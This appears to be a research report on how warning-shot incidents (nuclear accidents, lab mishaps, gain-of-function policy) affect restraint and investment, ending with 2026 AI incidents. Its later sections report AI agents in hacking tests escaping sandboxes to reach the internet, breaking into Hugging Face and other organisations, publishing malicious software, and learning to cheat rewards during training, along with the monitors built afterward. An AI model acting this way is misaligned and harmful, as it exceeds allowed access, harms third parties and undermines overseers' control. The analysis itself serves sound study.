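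Moving nuclear tests underground greatly reduced the new fallout that people far from the test sites breathed and ate, although the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground explosions leaked radioactive material into the air. The move also removed much of the harm that had turned fishermen, parents and foreign governments against testing, which probably made it harder for campaigners to stop the tests altogether.

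### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States imposed a naval blockade, and nuclear war seemed possible for several days until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Both governments could see how close they had come to war, so this near miss should have influenced them more than most.

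During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. American negotiators had already proposed rapid communications in April 1962 as part of a disarmament plan. The crisis gave both sides an urgent reason to adopt the idea without the rest of the plan, and neither had to give up any weapons to do so.

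The test ban is harder to attribute to the crisis. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year under a complete ban. The Americans wanted eight to ten, later reduced to seven, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The crisis helped revive the talks but did not settle this main dispute. Historians generally think it made both leaders keener on an agreement, but they also cite other causes, such as public fear of fallout and Khrushchev's quarrel with China. The Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg connects the treaty to a wider settlement under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons.

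During the negotiations, the Soviet Union was also expanding its missile force. It had a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the crisis, but by 1970 it had more than the United States, which had 1,054. Many historians attribute at least part of this build-up to the humiliation of having to retreat. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, reportedly warned an American official soon after the crisis that his country would never let this happen again.

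The dates support only part of that explanation. The Soviet government approved development of the heavy R-36 missile in April 1962, six months before the crisis, so the crisis can't have prompted it. It approved the lighter UR-100, which it would build in much larger numbers, in March 1963. The crisis may have influenced that decision and the number of missiles the Soviet Union eventually deployed, although Khrushchev's successors, who took over in 1964, made many of the choices.

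After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet leaders could believe that nuclear war had been dangerously close, which was a reason to install a hotline. They also had a reason to build more missiles if they believed they had lost the confrontation because they had fewer than the United States. If historians are right that the Soviets reacted to this weakness by building more, the crisis increased investment in military capability even though it made both sides more careful.

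### Bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule

From the early 1960s the American air force kept about a dozen B-52 bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, a practice called airborne alert, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground.

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker while refuelling over the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of its four nuclear bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 caught fire and crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland, killing one crew member. The explosives in all four of its bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the ice. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

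After the Thule crash, the air force almost immediately stopped carrying nuclear weapons on its airborne alert flights. The crash settled a dispute in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, already had a cheaper alternative. He had tried to end the practice in 1966 because missiles had made the flights less important, new radars gave earlier warning of an attack, and he expected to save more than $100 million a year. The generals resisted, and the two sides compromised on four flights a day.

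Nuclear-armed bombers stayed ready on runways until 1991. By then, missiles in underground silos and on submarines had long since taken over much of the bombers' role as a force that could survive a surprise attack. The United States completed its force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines by 1967, before the Thule crash, so the crash didn't cause this shift.

The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s as engineers fitted several to each missile. The total number of warheads fell after peaking at about 31,000 in 1967, but the government retired mostly short-range weapons and weapons designed to shoot down aircraft. The falling total is therefore poor evidence that the government responded to the crashes by disarming.

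The accidents encouraged some safety investment. Weapon designers later adopted explosives that are much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash, but the first bombs with them did not enter service until the 1970s.

### What organisations learn from near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan found many accidents like these that the public had never heard of. In *The Limits of Safety*, he argues that political manoeuvring, cover-ups and a failure to understand the accidents have limited what people learned from them. Two chapters cover the Cuban crisis and another covers the Thule crash.

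His conference paper *Limits of safety* identifies three conditions that limit the safety of organisations in charge of nuclear weapons. The organisations are so complex that an extra safety device often shares a hidden weakness with the device it backs up, so a single cause can disable both. Their parts are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one quickly causes failures in others. Finally, people in these organisations have interests of their own, which hinder learning from accidents and near-accidents.

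The Thule bomber was circling the base as a safety measure, so that its crew could tell commanders whether the early-warning radar there had been attacked or had only lost contact. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion when it crashed, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

An incident during the Cuban missile crisis shows how tight coupling can spread a false alarm from one base to others. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and sounded the sabotage alarm. This set off other alarms in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear missiles, believing that a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

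The third condition matters most for investment. A commander who reports a near miss risks damaging his career and his unit's budget, and can avoid this by describing the event as proof that the safeguards worked. If he keeps it secret, legislators can't respond to it. Officials could not hide the crashes at Palomares and Thule for long because the bombers had come down in other countries, and the *Lucky Dragon* had taken the evidence of Castle Bravo to Japan. Near misses at home were much easier to conceal. The accidents that became warning shots may therefore have been the hardest to hide rather than the most dangerous.

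*The Limits of Safety* compares two theories of accidents. Sagan favours normal accident theory, the view that occasional serious failures are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems. Its rival is high reliability theory, the view that backup systems, strict discipline and trial-and-error learning can make even a hazardous organisation very safe.

Supporters of high reliability theory have a good argument, since no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The fixes also worked on the hazards they addressed. No bomber on airborne alert has scattered plutonium since 1968, because those flights stopped. Locks that require a code made it harder for a lone officer or a thief to use a weapon.

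The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The American military has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 2% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 52% chance of getting through all 32 without one. Even if the risk had been 9% each time, that chance would have been about 1 in 20. Many of the accidents involved weapons without their nuclear cores, so fewer than 32 were real tests of whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion.

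Sagan also argues that the near misses count against high reliability theory because individual common sense, rather than the system, often prevented disaster. The officer at Volk Field is a good example. High reliability theorists can reply that an organisation that trains its officers well deserves some credit for their common sense. The two sides disagree partly about whether people count as part of the system.

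The fixes may have made each weapon much safer, but that is not evidence that the government had become more restrained. Safer handling made it easier to justify keeping thousands of warheads ready for use. This resembles the risk compensation Stafford and colleagues describe, although the United States would probably have kept a large arsenal anyway while the Soviet Union was expanding its own.

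### Gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

Pathogen research has had public accidents and an official funding ban. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, revealed that about 75 of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax. A scientist had used a process that may have failed to kill the bacteria, according to PBS's *Following anthrax, bird flu incidents, CDC reviews lab safety protocol*.

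The investigation also found that CDC staff had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent the mixture to another laboratory. According to the CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), the contamination most likely happened on 17 January, but the agency didn't recognise it until the other laboratory raised the alarm on 23 May, 18 weeks later. The same summer, scientists found forgotten vials on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reports that tests on them found live smallpox virus.

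Sagan's point about secrecy applies to pathogen laboratories too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC outlines 5 incidents in which deadly pathogens were mishandled* (2014), the CDC disclosed five incidents from the previous decade in which government laboratories had improperly sent each other dangerous germs. The agency closed two laboratories and stopped shipments of deadly pathogens. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Thomas Frieden told Congress that the incidents should never have happened and blamed inadequate procedures and oversight.

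On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government paused new funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more transmissible or more dangerous (U.S. government, 2014). It also asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop such work voluntarily.

None of the three accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. Workers had failed to kill one germ, contaminated a sample of another and lost track of a third. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* explains that the accidents led the government to reassess the risks of the more dangerous studies. A mistake that exposes 75 people to anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, could start a pandemic if it happened with an enhanced flu virus. Critics of the research already had a moratorium to propose, because bird flu researchers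 had observed a voluntary one in 2012. The accidents seem to have given them a chance to push for another.

The pause affected only 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Officials exempted 10 of them over the following years, as Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports. The United States was by then spending billions of dollars a year on biodefence, so stopping the other 11 projects could barely affect that total.

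The government had planned to finish its review in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three. The terms of the pause allowed funding to resume only after the government adopted a new policy, so every delay in the process extended the pause. Its length therefore doesn't show that officials became more worried. If the pause had expired automatically after a year, the same delays would have let the research restart without new rules.

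In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the funding restriction. The accidents had led to an additional review, in which a new framework guided decisions about whether to fund research on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

COVID-19 revived the argument over gain-of-function research. Although the origin of the pandemic remains disputed, President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, asserts that COVID-19 "revealed the risk of such practices". The order cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also required a suspension of federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

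The order also stopped a 2024 reform of research oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it. On 7 May the NIH announced that it would no longer accept applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its later notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists June 2025 instructions on terminating or suspending projects already under way.

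Trump's order had set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, but officials took 441 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the research could have serious consequences for society. Research that only might have such an outcome can still get funding if an independent board concludes that it doesn't fall under the ban. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews, the same arrangement that made the 2014 pause last so long.

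This is a problem for Soares's 2022 claim that campaigners for a ban on gain-of-function research had achieved approximately nothing, though he was describing the first two years after the pandemic began and the policy has changed considerably since then. It also doesn't fit lc's expectation that a disaster of disputed origin will bring little regulation. The restriction came under a new president who blamed his predecessor for permitting the research, so a change in party politics probably mattered as much as the pandemic did. Still, a ban that came six years later shows that a warning shot can affect policy long after researchers have stopped looking for a response.

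The ban is also limited to federally funded research, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would require new legislation. On 17 November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described controls on privately funded research as something a working group would explore. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies if scientists later want to build such an agent with federal money. The government has promised to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but some research could move to computers or private laboratories in the meantime.

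Microbiologists object that the policy will weaken defences against outbreaks. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that he wants the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* had found both promising measures and threats to essential research in the 2025 order. Segal's proposal would continue the pattern of the nuclear cases by making the work safer without reducing it.

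The government is also partly following that approach. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed safety rules for all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. By November, the government had also introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### When restraint lasted

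The 1958 moratorium required the United States and the Soviet Union to stop nuclear testing altogether, and it collapsed. The 1963 treaty ended open testing by its signatories for good, but it allowed them to test underground. The United States had carried out 89 underground tests by the end of 1962, so its engineers knew they could continue to develop weapons that way. The Soviet Union had carried out only two, but it was free to catch up.

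The treaty was also easy to verify, because an explosion in the atmosphere releases debris that aircraft can collect far beyond the border. The United States discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949. Governments had no equally reliable way to detect small underground tests, and they refused to give those up. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that companies are more willing to stop when they can quickly see whether a rival has stopped.

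The United States could end airborne alert without verifying what the Soviet Union was doing, because it had decided that the flights were no longer worth their cost whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union had less success when it stopped nuclear testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987. The United States kept testing, with 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987 with 23 tests that year.

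Checking is harder for pathogens because a dangerous experiment can take place in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The 2026 policy relies on scientists to declare whether their own research falls under the ban. The review board may audit up to 25% of declarations that research falls outside the ban, so a false declaration has at least a 75% chance of avoiding a random audit that year. The penalty can be the loss of an institution's federal life-science funding for up to five years, but this can deter only people who depend on that money.

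These cases can't show which condition matters most, because the limits that lasted usually met more than one. The end of underground testing suggests that it matters a great deal how much military advantage a country would give up. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and neither the United States nor Russia had resumed by the Arms Control Association's October 2025 review. The Cold War had ended, so each had much less to gain from a better warhead. They gave up the substitute they had insisted on keeping in 1963, without a new accident to force them.

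## Companies and investors after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The harm was tiny compared with Chernobyl or the anthrax letters, but AI systems had clearly carried out the attacks, and both companies stopped some of their work in response. The following months provide a short record of how such incidents affect spending on general-purpose AI.

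### The incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face began with hacking tests that OpenAI ran on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck on their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent, shared their discoveries with one another and got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Over the next two days they extended their access and obtained some private data, but the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group.

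Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity inside the company on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. OpenAI later admitted that one of its teams had seen some of the behaviour in late May. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Before July, OpenAI monitored much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

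The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents involving three models and three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

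On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

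The incidents therefore came as a series, and research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that a series is more likely to bring change than a single disaster. They also fit Sagan's point about concealment. Hugging Face could disclose the attack on it, much as the *Lucky Dragon* brought the evidence of Castle Bravo home to Japan. The victims in the Anthropic incidents couldn't have done so, and the office of U.S. Rep. Casar doubted in a letter that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

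### What the companies stopped

The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. If a model can get the reward by cheating, RL may teach it to cheat. OpenAI found increasing amounts of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because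 of early evidence that Astra, its next main model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model at that level could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

That second reason makes it harder to attribute the pause to the incident, since OpenAI might have held Astra back even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of hacking concerns.

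OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so the break-in can't have delayed the run by more than six weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October. OpenAI says this second pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

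Meanwhile, OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Company | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Ended after two weeks, by 18 August |
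| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most capable models, September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests, from 23 July | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Most RL resumed by 31 August, with some environments still off |

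The RL environments in the last row are sets of practice tasks together with the software that scores them. Anthropic turned off the riskier ones for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause in training.

OpenAI's two general pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Other research continued during the first pause or soon after it. In mid-August, while the largest training run was still on hold, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began keeping track, according to Fortune (2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents. Small experiments help a company plan its next large training run, although they can't replace one.

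### Faster progress during the pauses

Anthropic's models kept improving too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings of the evaluation group METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Since October 2025 its models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

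METR's estimate averages a whole year, so a slowdown in August might not show up in it. The completion dates are better evidence on the pauses. They show that Anthropic continued to finish models while some of its environments were off, but not whether it would have finished them sooner without the pauses.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI systems helping with the research. Spending data alone might therefore not show the acceleration.

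Outsiders can check only part of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

### Spending on safety

In response to the break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of automated monitors, which examine what a model is doing and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. It now requires them for all RL training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitors need roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. Because this percentage doesn't apply to OpenAI's whole computing budget, it can't be used to calculate the company's total spending on monitoring.

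OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". This fits Christiano's forecast, since OpenAI acted without waiting for a new law.

But the new safeguards also allowed capability work to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run once they were in place and released Astra six days later. Players in Intelligence Rising behaved similarly as they prepared for deployment. The safety work may still have made the models safer. In tests modelled on the July attack, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, though, and the September incident came less than three weeks after the launch.

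Anthropic's best-known safety measure, the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, can't be a response to the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the transfer to a campaign that began in early April, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as one of the changes that followed the incidents. During the campaign, some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

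Anthropic gave up more capability work for this than for most of the measures it reported after July. It did so because its new model was valuable enough to attract skilled attackers and its own use of agents was growing quickly. That spring, it had also frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These measures did not prevent the incidents, because Anthropic had largely overlooked tests run by outside companies in the campaign. The July review led to new monitoring of those tests and stricter rules for the companies that run them.

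### Data-centre budgets

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure from July to September, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies like these, so a serious loss of confidence in AI should eventually affect these budgets.

Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $172 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an average increase of about 15% a quarter. At that rate, they would have spent about $198 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so their actual spending was roughly $12 billion above trend.

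Amazon accounts for all of that excess. Its spending rose 44% in one quarter, to $78.7 billion, while the other three's combined spending rose about 12%, a little below their earlier average. Amazon didn't change its forecast for the year, so the jump may only be due to equipment arriving earlier than usual. Whether the figures seem to show that the incidents sped up or slowed investment therefore depends on whether Amazon is included.

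Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, about 30% more than a year earlier but well below the $50.7 billion analysts had expected, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. It also cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that the cut was due to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, an ordinary delay that one could easily mistake for caution.

The four companies' spending plans for 2026 changed little after the summer. In January, the companies expected to spend at least $640 billion. Their combined forecast had risen to $720 billion to $745 billion by July, and was $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Most of the increase seems to predate the break-in, since Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* had already put the total at about $725 billion after the first-quarter results.

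Forecasts for 2027 are more informative, because executives made them after three months of news about escaped agents. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in total, unless the industry seriously slows down.

### Revenue, valuations and share prices

The AI developers publish much less about their finances, so many of the figures come from anonymous sources. These figures are usually for annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year.

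Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. At that rate of growth, it would have reached about $42 billion by mid-August 2026 and $49 billion by the end of September. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) reported more than $40 billion on 13 August, which is close to the trend. On 29 September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. Growth from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

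A single unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed its three incidents only on 30 July, so this figure can't show how customers responded to them.

Investors still seemed willing to pay high prices. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes OpenAI seeking a valuation 64% above the $852 billion of March, though investors had not necessarily agreed to it. OpenAI's revenue had also grown a great deal since March, which could explain the increase even if the incidents had no effect. In early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly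 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, for $12.93 billion, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). The attack evidently had not made the platform unsellable, but determining whether it affected the price would require knowing what Nvidia was prepared to pay before July.

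Shares in Alphabet, a large AI spender, fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 28 October, for reasons that had little to do with safety. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* attributes the fall to disappointing profits, slower advertising growth and the rising cost of AI. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on capital projects that quarter than its operations brought in. A year earlier, its operations had brought in $24.6 billion more than it spent on such projects. Microsoft's shares rose 4% the same evening, after it beat profit forecasts and spent less on data centres than analysts expected.

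The cash squeeze extends beyond Alphabet. Over twelve months the four companies together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down 70% from a year earlier. If they cut their spending plans in 2027, lack of cash will be a strong alternative to fear of AI as an explanation.

The table compares the main series with their earlier trends.

| Series | Before the incidents | Afterwards | Compared with trend |
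|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly capex, four companies | Up about 15% a quarter | Up 22% | About $12 billion above |
| The same without Amazon | Up about 15% a quarter | Up about 12% | About $3 billion below |
| Capex plans for 2026 | From $640 billion or more in January to about $725 billion in spring | $720–740 billion in October | The increase levelled off |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | More than tripled in 2025 | Over $40 billion in August; near $70 billion in September (unnamed sources) | On trend in August; above it in September if the report is right |
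| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion in March | About $1.4 trillion sought in September | Higher, but one earlier figure is not a trend |

### Why a few months of spending reveal so little

Most of the money spent after July was already committed, so an executive who became alarmed that month could do very little about the chips that arrived in September. Alphabet ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. The total is more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, although it includes energy and other supplies as well as computing. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that the commitments stretch past 2031.

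Suppose a company spends $100 billion one year and plans to spend $180 billion the next, with 80% of that already under contract. If an incident then alarms it into canceling half of the $36 billion not under contract, it will still spend $162 billion, 62% more than the year before.

Some commitments take even longer to appear in spending figures. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will begin paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Its capital expenditure in 2026 therefore understates how much construction it has initiated.

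Rapidly growing demand can also hide an effect. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, and Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48%. If worry about rogue agents had reduced Google Cloud's revenue by a tenth, its growth without the incidents would have been about 126%, and nobody could detect the loss from the published figure. Growth this fast does rule out a mass departure of customers.

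There is no good comparison group either, unlike in Galasso and Luo's study of scanners. The largest technology companies are spending so much of their capital on AI that few of their other budgets are independent of it. One could compare developers that had incidents with those that didn't, as with Cruise and Waymo, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents, and both continued to attract investment.

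The third quarter also began three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A better test would use the commitments in contracts signed after July, including how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to rent for 2028 and beyond.

### Restraint or advertising

After the companies warned the public that their products were dangerous, they sold more of them. Thickstun's explanation is that the warnings served as publicity, because an agent that can break into Hugging Face must be powerful.

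When OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused the breach at Hugging Face, it also argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers did (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender". Both companies thus treated the incident as a reason to use more AI.

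On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model with Critical hacking ability, and reported that it had a perfect score on a test of whether it could exploit known flaws. OpenAI released the model two days later. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Although a Critical rating is a warning to regulators, security companies may see it as evidence that the model would be useful to them.

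However, advertising doesn't explain the companies' delays and admissions very well. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have announced the danger and kept training. OpenAI delayed its largest run, dropped a product launch, and published an account of its own failures, including the signs it had ignored in May. Anthropic could probably have said nothing, because the organisations it contacted hadn't detected the intrusions. It also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and emphasised that its models had used basic techniques. That description does little to advertise the models' hacking ability, though it does help to reassure customers.

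OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to disclose besides honesty or publicity. Hugging Face had already reported the attack, and executives at other AI companies were pressing OpenAI for details within days of its first statement (Fortune (2026)). After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic would have looked much worse if someone else had later discovered Anthropic's own incidents.

The calls for an industry-wide slowdown are harder to interpret. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, did not. Less than two months later METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

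Several of the race models predict this behavior from a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down, though critics can call it hypocrisy. Anthropic distinguishes the pacing a company can do alone from pacing across the industry, which it says needs coordination with government and some means of verification. But a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would say the same thing. A general slowdown could also suit Anthropic commercially, since a company near the front has more to gain if every company keeps its current position.

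A promise is more persuasive if it requires a sacrifice from the company even when no other company keeps it. Anthropic has carried out one such promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Outside evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model they could make joint restraint easier. METR's separate study of Anthropic's research shows the limits of such access, because Anthropic could still remove confidential information before publication. Anthropic said it cut details that might speed up other developers. Withholding them serves both safety and its commercial interests.

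Motives may matter less to investment than the argument suggests. OpenAI could have been entirely sincere in July and still have convinced investors that AI agents were more capable than they had thought. But if this raised spending, the effect isn't visible at the three companies other than Amazon, where capital expenditure grew slightly more slowly than before. The pauses were real but short, and applied mostly to particular kinds of training, while the data centres for the next generation of models were already under construction.

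## Governments and militaries after the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused their work in 2026 and decided when to resume. Governments could have made such pauses compulsory or changed their own spending on AI. The United States matters most because the incidents happened at American companies and its armed forces buy a great deal of AI. Those forces also had a near miss that spring, which the public didn't hear about until September.

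### Civilian policy after July

The American government was worried about AI hacking before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 2 June 2026 the White House released an executive order setting up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with partners from the AI industry. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as "cyber weapons" and said their makers had a duty to be careful.

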